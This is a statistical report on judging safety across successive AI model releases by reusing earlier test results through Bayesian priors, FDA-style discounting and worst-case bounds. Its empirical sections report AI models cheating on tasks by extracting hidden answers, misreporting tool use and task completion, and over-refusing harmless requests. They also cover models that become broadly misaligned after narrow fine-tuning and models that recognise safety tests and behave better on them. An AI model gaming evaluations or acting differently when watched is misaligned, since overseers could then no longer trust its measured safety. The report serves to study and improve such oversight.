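Six of the 11 fine-tunes produced changes of 3.1 points or less, and the smallest of these could be sampling error. Three produced changes of more than 13 points. A bell curve with the same root-mean-square change would put only about three of the 11 within 3.1 points of zero. This is some evidence that most changes are small and a few are large, but 11 models are too few to establish it.

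Han and Takahashi report a larger average loss for the Llama group, 4.9 points, because they include the raw model from before instruction training. That model scored 17.5 points lower than the instruction-trained model, but it was the starting point for that model, not a fine-tune of it. The seven Llama fine-tunes lost 3.1 points on average.

The Qwen fine-tune that gained 18.5 points on harmful requests lost 29.7 points on a separate test of whether models answer harmless ones, apparently because it refused more requests of both kinds. An assessor who looked only at harmful requests would count this as a great improvement, but users might find the model less useful.

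A fine-tune's stated purpose was a poor guide to its safety. One model trained on harmful data lost 2.7 points, while two made for coding lost 3.1 and 13.5. Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models when selecting the panel and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so the proportions do not measure how often an ordinary company's fine-tune becomes much less safe.

### Emergent misalignment

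Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to produce insecure computer code. Fraser and colleagues recount that the model then behaved badly on a range of unrelated questions too, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. In November 2026, Han and Takahashi still listed it among the main findings on how fine-tuning weakens safety.

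Emergent misalignment shows that a coding fine-tune can change more than how a model writes code, so a developer can't assume that the parent's results for medical advice or hate speech still hold. The developer needs at least a small test of each important category, even for a fine-tune with a narrow purpose.

Because the damage is broad, a small test has a fair chance of detecting it. Suppose the failure rate rises to 10% in each of five harm categories. Testing ten prompts in one category would miss the change 35% of the time, compared with only 0.5% for ten prompts in each of the five. Testing several categories is less effective when the damage is confined to one.

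The coding model whose safety score fell 13.5 points also lost 16.9 points on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, so the training may have damaged the model overall rather than produced another case of emergent misalignment. An assessor can't tell the cause from the fall in the safety score alone, but needs to know it to predict how the next fine-tune will affect safety.

### Successive releases on the same test

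The most useful measurements for new releases keep the test fixed while the model changes. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 and had five successive OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write the next response to each. A grading model then checked the responses for 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

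One of them was the calculator hacking mentioned earlier, in which GPT-5.1 used its search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. GPT-5.1 did this about as often in the old conversations as in real use. Results from earlier models could not have given much warning, because the behaviour did not yet exist in them. For each of 18 kinds of misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their rates in the old conversations and in real use. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, so the fixed test captured real differences between releases, though imperfectly.

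OpenAI's system cards report results on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether these results had predicted the direction of change when the rate of a misbehavior in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The results predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13 cases, about what chance would give, while replaying ordinary conversations did so in 12 of 13. Using the same test on two versions therefore makes them comparable on that test, but the difference may not carry over to users.

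The American evaluator METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's score depended heavily on how evaluators treated the cheating. A prior fitted to the earlier models' cheating rates would have given little probability to a rate above all of them, unless the prior's spread was large.

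A small experiment in the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how much a comparison between two releases can depend on the wording of a test. The experiment tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 on a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Half of the comparison used the original prompt, and the other half added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

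| Prompt | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Change between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 34% | −23 points |
| With the added line | 53% | 7% | −46 points |

Either row would suggest that the new release was safer, but one improvement is twice as large as the other. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. They are still a reason not to calculate a between-version spread from tests whose wording has changed.

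More comparisons on a common test should soon be possible. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that covered 56 models at launch in December 2026. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals.

An assessor should use the separate refusal rates instead of the combined score, which can hide a rise in failures. For example, suppose refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. If a new release refuses 95% of harmful requests instead of 98%, but answers 86% of harmless ones instead of 80%, the combined score stays at 92 while the failure rate on harmful requests rises from 2% to 5%. Artificial Analysis tests companies' models through the companies' own online services, but runs open models without separate safety filters. A difference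 between a company's model and an open model may therefore reflect the safeguards as much as the weights.

### The same model in different settings

A new setting can change a failure rate as much as a new release. Sheahan and Carroll compared each model's failure rate in the old public conversations with its rate in real ChatGPT use. The two sets of conversations were two or three years apart. On average, the two rates differed by a factor of 3.6, and 95% of the pairs were within a factor of 11. Some of the difference was sampling noise, since many of the failures were very rare.

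The old chats predicted failures connected with agent work, such as lying about tools or misreporting whether a task was finished, much less accurately than other failures. The errors for these six categories were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The real conversations came from ChatGPT, which has far less agent use than OpenAI's coding product Codex, so the study does not show how well the old chats would predict failures in Codex. An assessor has little basis for estimating an agent's failure rate from chat results without testing the agent.

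Tools may explain some of the largest differences, including the failed forecast of calculator hacking for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including tools that behaved unrealistically. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the real environment. Changes in what users asked for mattered less.

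Instructions and technical settings can also affect test results. METR believes the prompts in its agent software can influence how often models cheat. Fraser and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama fine-tunes more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. A correction learned from one model may therefore be wrong for another. An assessor should at least keep such settings constant across the versions being pooled.

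### Evaluation awareness

The same test can measure something different in a newer model. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models often show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognise when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may give the answers evaluators expect instead of behaving as it does with users.

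Other developers' models show the same trend. According to The Information, Anthropic found that its Mythos model mentioned being tested more often than its predecessors did. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Safety training may also increase this awareness. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher who studied OpenAI's o3 says that some of the training meant to improve its behaviour at least doubled its awareness of tests. A better score after such training could therefore come partly from better recognition of the test as well as better behaviour.

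#### What the model thinks the test is for

Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. The models worked as agents on long tasks and had to respond properly to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in real use.

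The OpenAI researchers think the models often misunderstood the test's purpose. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. In an experiment, telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or a wrong one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

This seems to conflict with the Fable 5.2 result, where one line about a benchmark reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. The results may differ because that line also said the benchmark measured behaviour, which could have revealed its purpose, or because the models came from different companies. Whatever the explanation, an assessor cannot assume that awareness always lowers the measured failure rate, so a standard correction for it would be unsafe.

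#### The effect on pooled rates

Let r be the share of test prompts on which a version recognises the test. Its measured failure rate is then

r × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not).

Suppose that every release fails on 1% of the prompts it recognises as tests and 5% of the others. A release that recognises 10% of the test prompts has a measured failure rate of 4.6%, and one that recognises 80% has a measured rate of 1.8%. If real users' requests are almost never mistaken for tests, both releases fail about 5% of the time in use, even though the second looks much safer in testing. The chance of seeing no failures in 50 prompts is 40% at the measured rate of 1.8%, but only 8% at the real rate of 5%.

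Pooling cannot remove this error. If all the earlier releases recognised the tests equally often, they would share a bias, as with the faulty grader, that would not show up in the estimated spread. If recognition rose from one release to the next, the assessor would see a trend towards safety that did not exist in real use. The assessor could not detect either problem from the failure counts alone.

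Anthropic tried to measure the effect directly in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing one of the model's internal signals for recognising tests, according to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, to a rate above that of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers did not suppress the same signal in the older models, whose rates might have risen too.

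Outside assessors usually cannot alter a model's internal signals, but they can make tests more realistic. Models showed about as much evaluation awareness in Williams and colleagues' replayed conversations as in real use, and far less than in traditional tests. Without such conversations, an assessor can still record how often each version mentions being tested and treat a large change as a reason not to pool the versions' results. This check is incomplete because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

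### How wide and what shape the prior should be

To apply these measurements to the running example, we should compare changes in log-odds, because a rise of 10 percentage points is a larger relative change from a failure rate of 2.8% than from 30%. The example's spread of 1.07 points is about 0.39 in log-odds.

| Comparison | Spread in log-odds | Equivalent near a rate of 2.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Same training, different seed (Fraser and colleagues, widest case) | 0.2 | 0.5 points |
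| 20 fine-tunes on harmless tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 0.3, after an average rise of 0.33 | 0.8 points, after a rise of about 1 point |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, 20 kinds of misbehaviour (Williams and colleagues) | 0.5 | 1.3 points |

The spread in the last row is calculated from the earlier result that 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. If the changes followed a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation would be 0.68, which means that a typical rate roughly doubled or halved. The difference between two independent versions has a standard deviation √2 times that of either version, so dividing by √2 gives a between-version spread of 0.48.

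A spread of about 1 point is therefore realistic for the running example, but not cautious. With a spread of 1.3 points, the five earlier releases would count for as much as about 160 prompts instead of 236. None of the measured figures transfers exactly to the example, because the fine-tuned models were small and had failure rates far above 2.8%, and the OpenAI figures cover 20 kinds of misbehaviour in only one pair of releases.

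The evidence on how these changes are distributed is mixed. The public fine-tunes fit a pattern of mostly small changes with a few large jumps. The 20 fine-tunes on harmless tasks look more like a general shift towards harm, with no clear outliers. Changes between OpenAI's releases were normally moderate, but the appearance of calculator hacking and the record cheating rate of GPT-5.6 Sol show that a new release can behave in a way its predecessors did not. It would be reckless for an assessor to use a narrow bell curve, because it treats such jumps as practically impossible.

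Suppose, as an invented example, that nine in ten releases have failure rates close to the expected 2.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, and that the other one in ten can differ much more, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The overall standard deviation is 0.55. A bell curve with that spread gives a 0.2% chance that the next release's failure rate exceeds 12.6%, but the true chance is 1.4%, about eight times as high. The bell curve also overstates how common moderate changes are, so using it gives old data too little weight for an ordinary release.

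With a history of five releases, the assessor may not even get the overall spread right. There is a 59% chance that none of the five belongs to the group that may jump, and the estimated spread would then probably be close to 0.3. If the sixth release has ten failures in 50 prompts, its estimated failure rate depends heavily on the bell curve chosen:

| Standard deviation of the bell curve | Estimated rate after 10 failures in 50 |
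|---|---|
| 0.3, fitted to ordinary releases | 6.6% |
| 0.55, fitted to all releases | 11.8% |
| 1.5, fitted to releases that may jump | 18.2% |

These figures use a normal approximation for the test results. With a normal prior, the new test gets the same weight whether or not its result is surprising, as long as the sampling noise is the same. A prior wide enough to allow for large changes protects against a bad release, but it makes less use of the old data for ordinary releases. Increasing the prior's standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.55 reduces the weight of the old data from the equivalent of about 410 prompts to 120. Robust mixture priors and priors with heavier tails can avoid much of this trade-off.

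## Giving old data less weight when new tests disagree

A normal prior gives old results the same weight whether a new test confirms or contradicts them. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1970s, because trials in children or in people with rare diseases often recruit too few patients and have to borrow data from earlier trials. The borrowed data usually come from control patients, who receive a placebo or the standard treatment. The same methods work for model releases, with harmful answers in place of patients' outcomes.

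The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes two ways to give old data less weight in its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Static discounting fixes the weight in advance. Dynamic discounting lowers the weight as the difference between the old and new results grows. Dynamic methods tend to have smaller errors when the results conflict, but the analyst has to choose how fast the weight falls.

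### Power and commensurate priors

The power prior is a static method. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1:

prior for θ ∝ (initial prior for θ) × (likelihood of the old data at θ)^a.

For pass-or-fail results, this simply multiplies the old counts by a. The five earlier releases in the running example gave 56 failures in 2,000 prompts, which now count as 56a failures in 2,000a prompts. If the initial prior is uniform, the estimate for the sixth release after y failures in 50 prompts is

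(1 + 56a + y) / (52 + 2,000a).

With ten failures, giving the old data full weight (a = 1) produces an estimated failure rate of 67/2,052, or 3.3%. A power of 0.05 counts the old data as 100 prompts and raises the estimate to 13.8/152, or 9.1%. The between-version spread can guide the choice of power. The beta prior fitted earlier counts as 236 prompts, which corresponds to a power of about 0.12. An assessor can also give each release its own power, such as a higher one for the fifth release if the developer built the sixth from it. But the powers stay the same even if the new release fails every prompt.

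The commensurate prior, which Hobbs and colleagues introduced in 2011, is dynamic. It centres the new rate on the old one and lets the data help determine how far apart the two may be. In log-odds,

new log-odds ~ normal(old log-odds, s²).

In the full version, s has its own prior. A simpler empirical Bayes version estimates s² as the squared gap between the two results minus the variance from sampling noise. The merged old data have log-odds of −3.55, and ten failures in 50 have log-odds of −1.39. The squared gap is 4.67 and the noise variance is 0.14, so s² is 4.53. The estimate then moves 97% of the way from the old result to the new one, which gives a failure rate of 19%. With four failures, the estimated rate is 6.4%. With two, the gap is smaller than noise alone would produce, so s² is zero and the method merges all the data. The zero-spread problem is worse here than before because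 s² is estimated from a single gap.

### The meta-analytic-predictive prior

The meta-analytic-predictive prior keeps the differences between the five releases, which merging the old data would hide. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the prediction for a new study from a Bayesian meta-analysis of several old ones. It is the full Bayes counterpart of the fitted beta prior because it averages over the uncertainty in the spread instead of using a single estimate of it.

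A rough version for the running example keeps the mean at 2.8% and gives the spread three possible values: 0.5 points with probability one quarter, 1.07 points with probability one half, and 2.5 points with probability one quarter. Ten failures in 50 are about 47 times as probable under the largest spread as under the middle one. After that result, the largest spread has a probability of 96%, and the estimated failure rate is 11.8%, compared with 5.8% when the spread was fixed at 1.07 points.

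This improves the estimate considerably, but it is still far below the observed 20%. The method assumes that the sixth release comes from the same population as the others, so it treats the surprising result as a sign that rates vary widely across that population. Weru and colleagues advise adding a component to the prior for the possibility that the old data do not apply at all.

### The robust mixture prior

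The robust mixture prior combines an informative part based on the old data with a vague part. For the sixth release, a half-and-half mixture is

0.5 × Beta(6.6, 229.6) + 0.5 × Beta(1, 1).

The first part is the fitted beta prior and the second is the uniform prior. New results update each part in the usual way, and they also change the weights. If w is the starting weight of the old-data part, its new weight is

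w × m_old / [w × m_old + (1 − w) × m_vague],

where m_old and m_vague are the probabilities that the two parts gave to the observed number of failures before the test. The uniform prior gives every count from 0 to 50 the same probability, 1/51 or 2.0%.

| Failures in 50 | Probability under the old-data part | New weight on the old-data part | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.6% | 93% | 2.3% |
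| 4 | 4.5% | 70% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 45% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 21.1% |

With four failures, the old-data part alone gives an estimate of 3.7%, and the uniform part alone gives 9.6%. Weighting them 70 to 30 gives 5.5%. With ten failures, the old data have almost no influence.

The protection raises the upper bound only slightly when the new release does well. After no failures, the 95% upper credible bound on the true failure rate is 4.0%, compared with 3.9% under the fitted beta prior alone. The following table compares the methods.

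| Prior | 0 failures | 4 failures | 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power prior, full weight | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Power prior, power of 0.05 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Fitted beta prior | 2.3% | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| Meta-analytic-predictive, rough version | 2.1% | 4.1% | 11.8% |
| Robust mixture, half and half | 2.3% | 5.5% | 21.1% |
| Uniform prior, no old data | 1.9% | 9.6% | 21.2% |

*Mixture priors for replication studies* (Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to real data from a psychology experiment and several attempts to repeat it. The original study found an effect of 0.21. If the original study and the paper's vague part start with equal weights, the weight on the original study rises to 90% after a replication that found an effect of 0.29, or falls to 8% after one that found −0.18.

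New results that neither agree nor clearly conflict with the old data are harder to summarise. After five failures, the posterior for the sixth release has two peaks, near 4% and 10%. The mean of 8.2% lies in the dip between them, so it describes neither possibility well. Weru and colleagues regard well-separated peaks as a sign that the conflict is unresolved. An assessor should then report the estimate from each part and its weight, or run more tests.

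### Choosing the weight and the vague part

The starting weight can be read as the probability that the old data apply to the new release, and setting it to 50% is as much a claim as any other value. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues mention the empirical Bayes choice, which is the weight that makes the new result most probable. This does not help much, because with a single new test that probability is a straight-line function of the weight, so the best value is almost always 0 or 1. In the running example, four failures would give the old data full weight and an estimate of 3.7%, while five would give them no weight and an estimate of 11.5%.

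Giving the weight its own prior produces the same estimated rate as fixing the weight at its prior mean, according to a 2023 result by Neuenschwander and colleagues that Weru and colleagues cite.

Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2026), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, suggest asking experts which new result would leave them exactly undecided about whether the old data are relevant. If an assessor answers three failures in 50 and the vague part is uniform, the starting weight must be 15%. Four failures would then give an estimate of 7.9% instead of 5.5%, while no failures would give 2.2%, almost the same as before. This question is easier to answer than one about an abstract weight, and the assessor can answer it before the test.

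The vague part of the prior matters as much as the weight, and making it vaguer can give the old data more influence. A very vague prior spreads its probability so widely that it assigns little to any particular result, so the mixture favors the old data even when they fit the new results badly. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues point out that if the vague part is infinitely wide, the mixture always pools completely.

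A second danger with failure rates is that Beta(0.01, 0.01), which counts for far fewer prompts than the uniform prior, puts about 47% of its probability on rates below 0.1% and the same amount on rates above 99.9%. If it replaces the uniform part of the half-and-half mixture, the estimate after four failures falls from 5.5% to 3.8%, because the old-data part keeps 97% of the weight. The estimate after no failures falls from 2.3% to 0.9%, because a test with no failures is likely under the half of Beta(0.01, 0.01) that lies near zero.

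Ratta and colleagues show that an assessor can avoid Lindley's paradox by lowering the starting weight as the vague part gets vaguer. This worked well in their pass-or-fail simulations with true rates from 10% to 90%, and it reduced the worst false-positive rate. But their theorem excludes tests with no events, the most common kind when failures are rare. For the sixth release with Beta(0.01, 0.01), their rule would reduce the starting weight to 0.5% to match the uniform mixture. Fifty clean answers would then give an estimated failure rate of 0.03%. No test of 50 prompts can justify an estimate that low, so the uniform prior is a better choice here.

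An assessor who works in log-odds must also choose the centre and shape of the vague part. Weru and colleagues simulated trials with 20 new patients and 15 old ones. When they centred a normal vague part on the old mean and gave it one patient's worth of information, the false-positive rate rose towards 100% as the conflict between old and new data grew. A t distribution, which has heavier tails, removed this rise over the range they studied, but it produced slightly more false positives under moderate conflict.

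### When the new test is too small

Dynamic methods can only respond to disagreement that the new test reveals. Suppose an assessor tests the sixth release on ten prompts and one answer is harmful. The observed rate is 10%, more than three times the old average, but the half-and-half mixture raises the weight on the old data from 50% to 70%, because one failure in ten is not surprising for a release with a true rate near 3%.

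Fifty prompts are better, but if the sixth release has a true failure rate of 8%, there is still a 63% chance that it fails four times or fewer, and any such result increases the weight on the old data. With 200 prompts, the chance of an increase falls only to about 36%, although the new results also have much more influence of their own.

Pan found the same weakness in simulated trials with 25 new control patients. The old controls had a response rate of 15% and the new ones 30%, so the old data made an ineffective treatment look effective. With 250 old controls, a robust mixture lowered their average weight only from 50% to 45%, and the false-positive rate was 10%, although the design aimed for 2.5%. With 50 old controls, the false-positive rate was 6.6%. The larger group received slightly less weight but shifted the estimate more.

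Complete pooling was far worse, with a false-positive rate of 62.7%, so the mixture prevented most of the damage. But a developer who keeps testing old releases while barely testing the new one could have the same problem as Pan's larger trials. More old data narrow the informative part of the mixture without making the new test better at detecting a difference.

### The cost in false approvals

In a safety test, the equivalent of a false positive is approving a release that is too dangerous. Suppose an assessor approves the sixth release if there is at least a 95% probability that its failure rate is below 6%. The prior determines how many failures in 50 prompts the rule allows:

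| Prior | Failures allowed | Chance of approval if the true rate is 6% | Chance of approval if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no old data | 0 | 4.5% | 36% |
| Robust mixture, half and half | 2 | 42% | 92% |
| Fitted beta prior | 4 | 82% | 99.7% |

Borrowing greatly increases power, the chance that a good release passes, but it also makes a bad release much more likely to pass. Using the robust mixture is stricter than using the fitted prior, but 42% of releases exactly at the limit still pass.

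No better method of borrowing from old data can avoid this trade-off. The best way to distinguish a release with a 2% failure rate from one with a 6% rate, using 50 independent answers, is to set a limit on failures and approve the release if it stays within it. The old data were fixed before the test, so they can only change the limit. If at most 5% of releases with a 6% rate may pass, the limit has to be zero, because allowing one failure would approve 19% of them. An assessor who could accept 42% could allow two failures without using any old data.

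Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved in 2020 that, whenever a best test of this kind exists, borrowing from old data cannot raise power if the false-positive rate is strictly controlled. Weru and colleagues therefore recommend comparing borrowing with an ordinary test that has the same false-positive rate, rather than a stricter one.

Borrowing old control data can help a little more in trials that have both new treatment patients and new controls. If the old and new controls are nearly alike, borrowing can lower the false-positive rate and raise power at the same time, but it is hard to know that they are alike. In one of Weru and colleagues' simulations, borrowing raised power by up to 9.8 percentage points if the difference between old and new controls was known to be at most 0.1 standard deviations. If the difference could be as large as 0.5, the gain was at most 0.8 points and the false-positive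 rate could reach 5.2% instead of 2.5%. The same would apply to an assessor who tests an old release again alongside the new one.

#### Whether a justified prior changes the standard

Defenders of borrowing reply that strict control of the false-positive rate is the wrong standard, because it requires protection even in cases that the old data make improbable, which amounts to ignoring those data. The FDA accepts part of this argument. When a prior accurately summarises the existing evidence, its guidance allows a decision based directly on the posterior probability, without calibration to a fixed false-positive rate. The FDA also advises against using that rate to measure how much a prior borrows.

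The two sides are counting different things. With the half-and-half mixture as the prior, 42% of releases with a true rate of 6% are approved. But if that mixture correctly describes how releases vary, only 1.7% of approved releases have a true rate above 6%. Most of the other approved releases are like their predecessors, and releases that differ greatly usually fail the test. A regulator would want the second figure, provided the prior is right.

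If only one release in ten resembled its predecessors, instead of one in two, 8.4% of approved releases would be above the limit. The guidance recommends this kind of check, which simulates cases from a different prior than the one used in the analysis. In Ratta and colleagues' simulated trial, which used a robust mixture prior and a 5% target, the false-positive rate averaged 4.9% over the mixture itself but almost 30% over a very wide range of possible conflicts.

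The reply is sound in principle, but it makes the conclusion depend entirely on the prior. Five releases are too few to tell whether the chance that a sixth is unrelated is 10% or 50%, and a developer benefits from the lower figure. A tipping-point analysis can show this dependence by finding the smallest starting weight that would still support the conclusion. If the sixth release fails twice, it can be approved only if the old data start with a weight of at least 42%, so an assessor who thinks 30% is more reasonable would not approve it.

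Under this rule, the fitted beta prior would let a release pass without any testing, because it already gives a 99.2% probability that the failure rate is below 6%. The FDA warns of the same problem in trials in children that borrow data from adults, where the adult data alone would often satisfy the success criteria if they were not discounted. The half-and-half mixture avoids this problem because its starting probability is only 53%.

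### Qualify-Then-Borrow

All these methods weight old data according to whether they agree with the new results. Agreement can be misleading when both tests share a fault. If the sixth release, like its predecessors, recognises most test prompts and behaves unusually well on them, a clean test raises the weight on the old data to 93%, even though both sets of results overstate how well the models behave in real use.

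This is why Pan classifies old data before comparing any results. The full Qualify-Then-Borrow framework has five steps:

1. Define exactly what the analysis should estimate.
2. Compare the old data's origin, measurements and population with that definition.
3. Classify the data as qualified, repairable or not qualified.
4. Use qualified data as they are, repair the repairable data, and exclude the rest.
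5. Apply a borrowing method, such as the robust mixture, to whatever remains.

Whether a fault in old data can be repaired depends on which records survive. Pan describes a cancer trial that measures response after two cycles of treatment, while an old study reports the best response over four. Researchers can work out the old study's two-cycle result only if it kept its assessment dates as well as the final answer. Similarly, evaluators can regrade old model responses only if the responses themselves were saved. A repair can also make the old and new results agree less, so it does not necessarily increase borrowing.

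The simulations show why discounting cannot replace this judgement. In one, the old study wrongly recorded 20% of non-responders as responders, and nobody could correct the records. Borrowing from 250 such patients with a robust mixture biased the estimated treatment effect by −4.8 percentage points, compared with −0.6 when Pan excluded them. The false-positive rate was only 1.0%, well below the limit, because the error made the treatment look worse than it was. An assessor who checked only false positives would therefore have missed the bias.

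The framework can exclude faulty data and still benefit from sound data. When the old and new controls matched, it left the ordinary mixture analysis unchanged, and the average squared error was 21–42% lower than without borrowing. But data that pass every check can still differ in ways nobody has noticed, as the old controls did in Pan's earlier example, where the false-positive rate reached 10%.

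The framework's weak point is the classification. Pan decided in advance how to classify each simulated source, so the study does not show whether two assessors would agree about a real one. The framework also sets no numerical threshold for how good a repair must be. With model releases, the developer often holds the only records of training data, graders and rejected candidates, so an outside assessor may be unable to check the classification. Recording the classification before the new test at least prevents the developer from changing it if the results are inconvenient.

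### The FDA's guidance

The FDA announced its draft guidance in January 2026. Comments had to arrive by March 13 to be considered for the final version (Federal Register, 2026), which does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The FDA labels the draft "not for implementation", and even a final version would contain only nonbinding recommendations.

Borrowing was already possible before the draft. In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, which doctors give to prevent repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*, after a main trial that formally included results from an earlier trial of the same product. This is a weak precedent for borrowing between model releases, because two trials of one product are more like repeated tests of a single model version than tests of successive releases.

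The draft's central message, according to Ji (2026) in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, is that companies must justify a Bayesian design with explicit success criteria, carefully chosen priors and an advance study of how the design performs. The draft does not prescribe one discounting method, but a company that borrows data must describe every source it used or excluded, including evidence against the product. It must also simulate what happens when the old and new results conflict, and report the final results under several degrees of borrowing.

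The FDA adds that it can help to choose the borrowing method before seeing the results of the old trials. The developer already knows the counts from the five earlier releases, so it is too late to do that here. The developer can still set the starting weight, the vague part and the approval rule before testing the sixth release, and publish them with a date.

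## Worst-case bounds for a new version

Fixing the prior before the test stops a developer from adjusting it to suit the results, but the prior can still be wrong. In conservative Bayesian inference, which software reliability researchers introduced in 2011, the assessor states only the few beliefs they can justify, such as a 90% chance that the new version is no worse than the old one, instead of choosing a single prior. Many priors are consistent with such a statement, and the assessor reports the worst result that any of them gives after the test.

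### Objections to a shared prior

Some reliability engineers, including some in the nuclear industry, use full Bayes models like those described earlier and call them two-stage models. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) object in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that assessors can rarely justify a probability for every possible value of the hyperparameters, let alone for every way several systems' failure rates might be related. They also object that these models require the old systems' records to be entirely relevant to the new system, which is hard to show for software.

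The objection about hyperparameters clearly applies to the running example, where three reasonable methods gave between-version spreads from 0.8 to 1.7 points. The objection about relevance is somewhat overstated, since rates can be exchangeable without being equal. However, exchangeability is often hard to defend.

*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) similarly argues that, for engineered systems in general, uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information in the old data. It therefore recommends modelling the change itself, which requires expert judgement. Littlewood and colleagues reduce that judgement to a single number.

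### Confidence in improvement

Let p be the old version's failure rate and q the new version's. The assessor states a confidence c, the probability that q is no higher than p. In the simplest case, p is known exactly. The expected value of q is then

c × (average q if it is no worse) + (1 − c) × (average q if it is worse).

The first average is at most p and the second is at most 1, so the expected rate is at most

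cp + (1 − c) = 1 − (1 − p)c.

If the old rate is 2.8% and c is 90%, the bound is 12.5%. It is this high because the assessor has not said how bad the new version would be if it were worse, so under the worst prior, a worse version would fail on every prompt.

Even a short test rules out such a version. After 50 prompts without a failure, the worst prior has to give the bad version a rate low enough to make that result believable, in this case about 4.8%. The expected failure rate then depends much less on c:

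| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Worst expected rate, no tests | Worst expected rate, 0 failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 12.5% | 2.9% |
| 67% | 35.2% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 51.4% | 3.3% |

The worst expected rate never falls below 2.8%, however many tests the new version passes, because "no worse" allows the two versions to be equally good. To get a lower figure, the assessor has to say how likely it is that the old version's rate was well below 2.8%. Littlewood and colleagues show that assigning some probability to the old system having no faults helps greatly. This may be reasonable for a simple reactor protection system, but hardly for a language model.

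Uncertainty about the old rate raises the bound. If the assessor is 1 − α confident that the old rate is at most p, the bound without tests becomes 1 − (c − α)(1 − p), if c is larger than α. The fifth release had 6 failures in 400, so with a flat prior an assessor can be 95% confident that its rate is below 2.9%. With c at 90%, the bound for the sixth release is 17.5%. The two doubts add up because the worst prior assumes that if the old rate was above 2.9%, the old version failed every time, so the new version could also fail every time and still be no worse.

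The hard part is choosing c, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on this belief. They suggest 50% as a cautious value for bug fixes, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. In the running example, the observed rate fell in three of the four changes between releases, which is weak support for a c of 90%. Even 50% could be too high for a fine-tune on harmless data, since 17 of the 20 such fine-tunes described earlier became less safe.

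### Why the old distribution is an optimistic prior

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the distribution for the old version's rate as the prior for the new version is optimistic once the new version starts passing tests, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose the old version's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. If we use the same prior for the new version, ten prompts without a failure almost rule out the 50% rate, and the expected rate falls to 1.1%. Now suppose that development would certainly have reduced a 50% rate to 10%. The 10% rate is harder to detect, because a version with that rate has a 35% chance of passing all ten tests. The expected rate after ten passes is therefore 3.5%.

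The worst-case failure rate can be almost 14 times the ordinary estimate in an example from Littlewood and colleagues. They take a Beta(1, 1000) distribution for the old system's failure rate, with a mean of about 1 in 1,000, and suppose the new system passes 100,000 tests. The ordinary calculation gives an expected failure rate of 1/101,001, or about 1 in 100,000. If the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is an improvement, the worst case is 13.5 in 100,000.

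Most of this difference comes from the 10% doubt, because under the worst prior the new system is worse in exactly the cases where the old one was best. Under Beta(1, 1000), the best 10% of cases have failure rates below 1.05 in 10,000, so no number of successful tests can bring the worst expected rate below that value. With 99% confidence, the worst case after 100,000 tests is 0.39 in 10,000, about four times the ordinary estimate.

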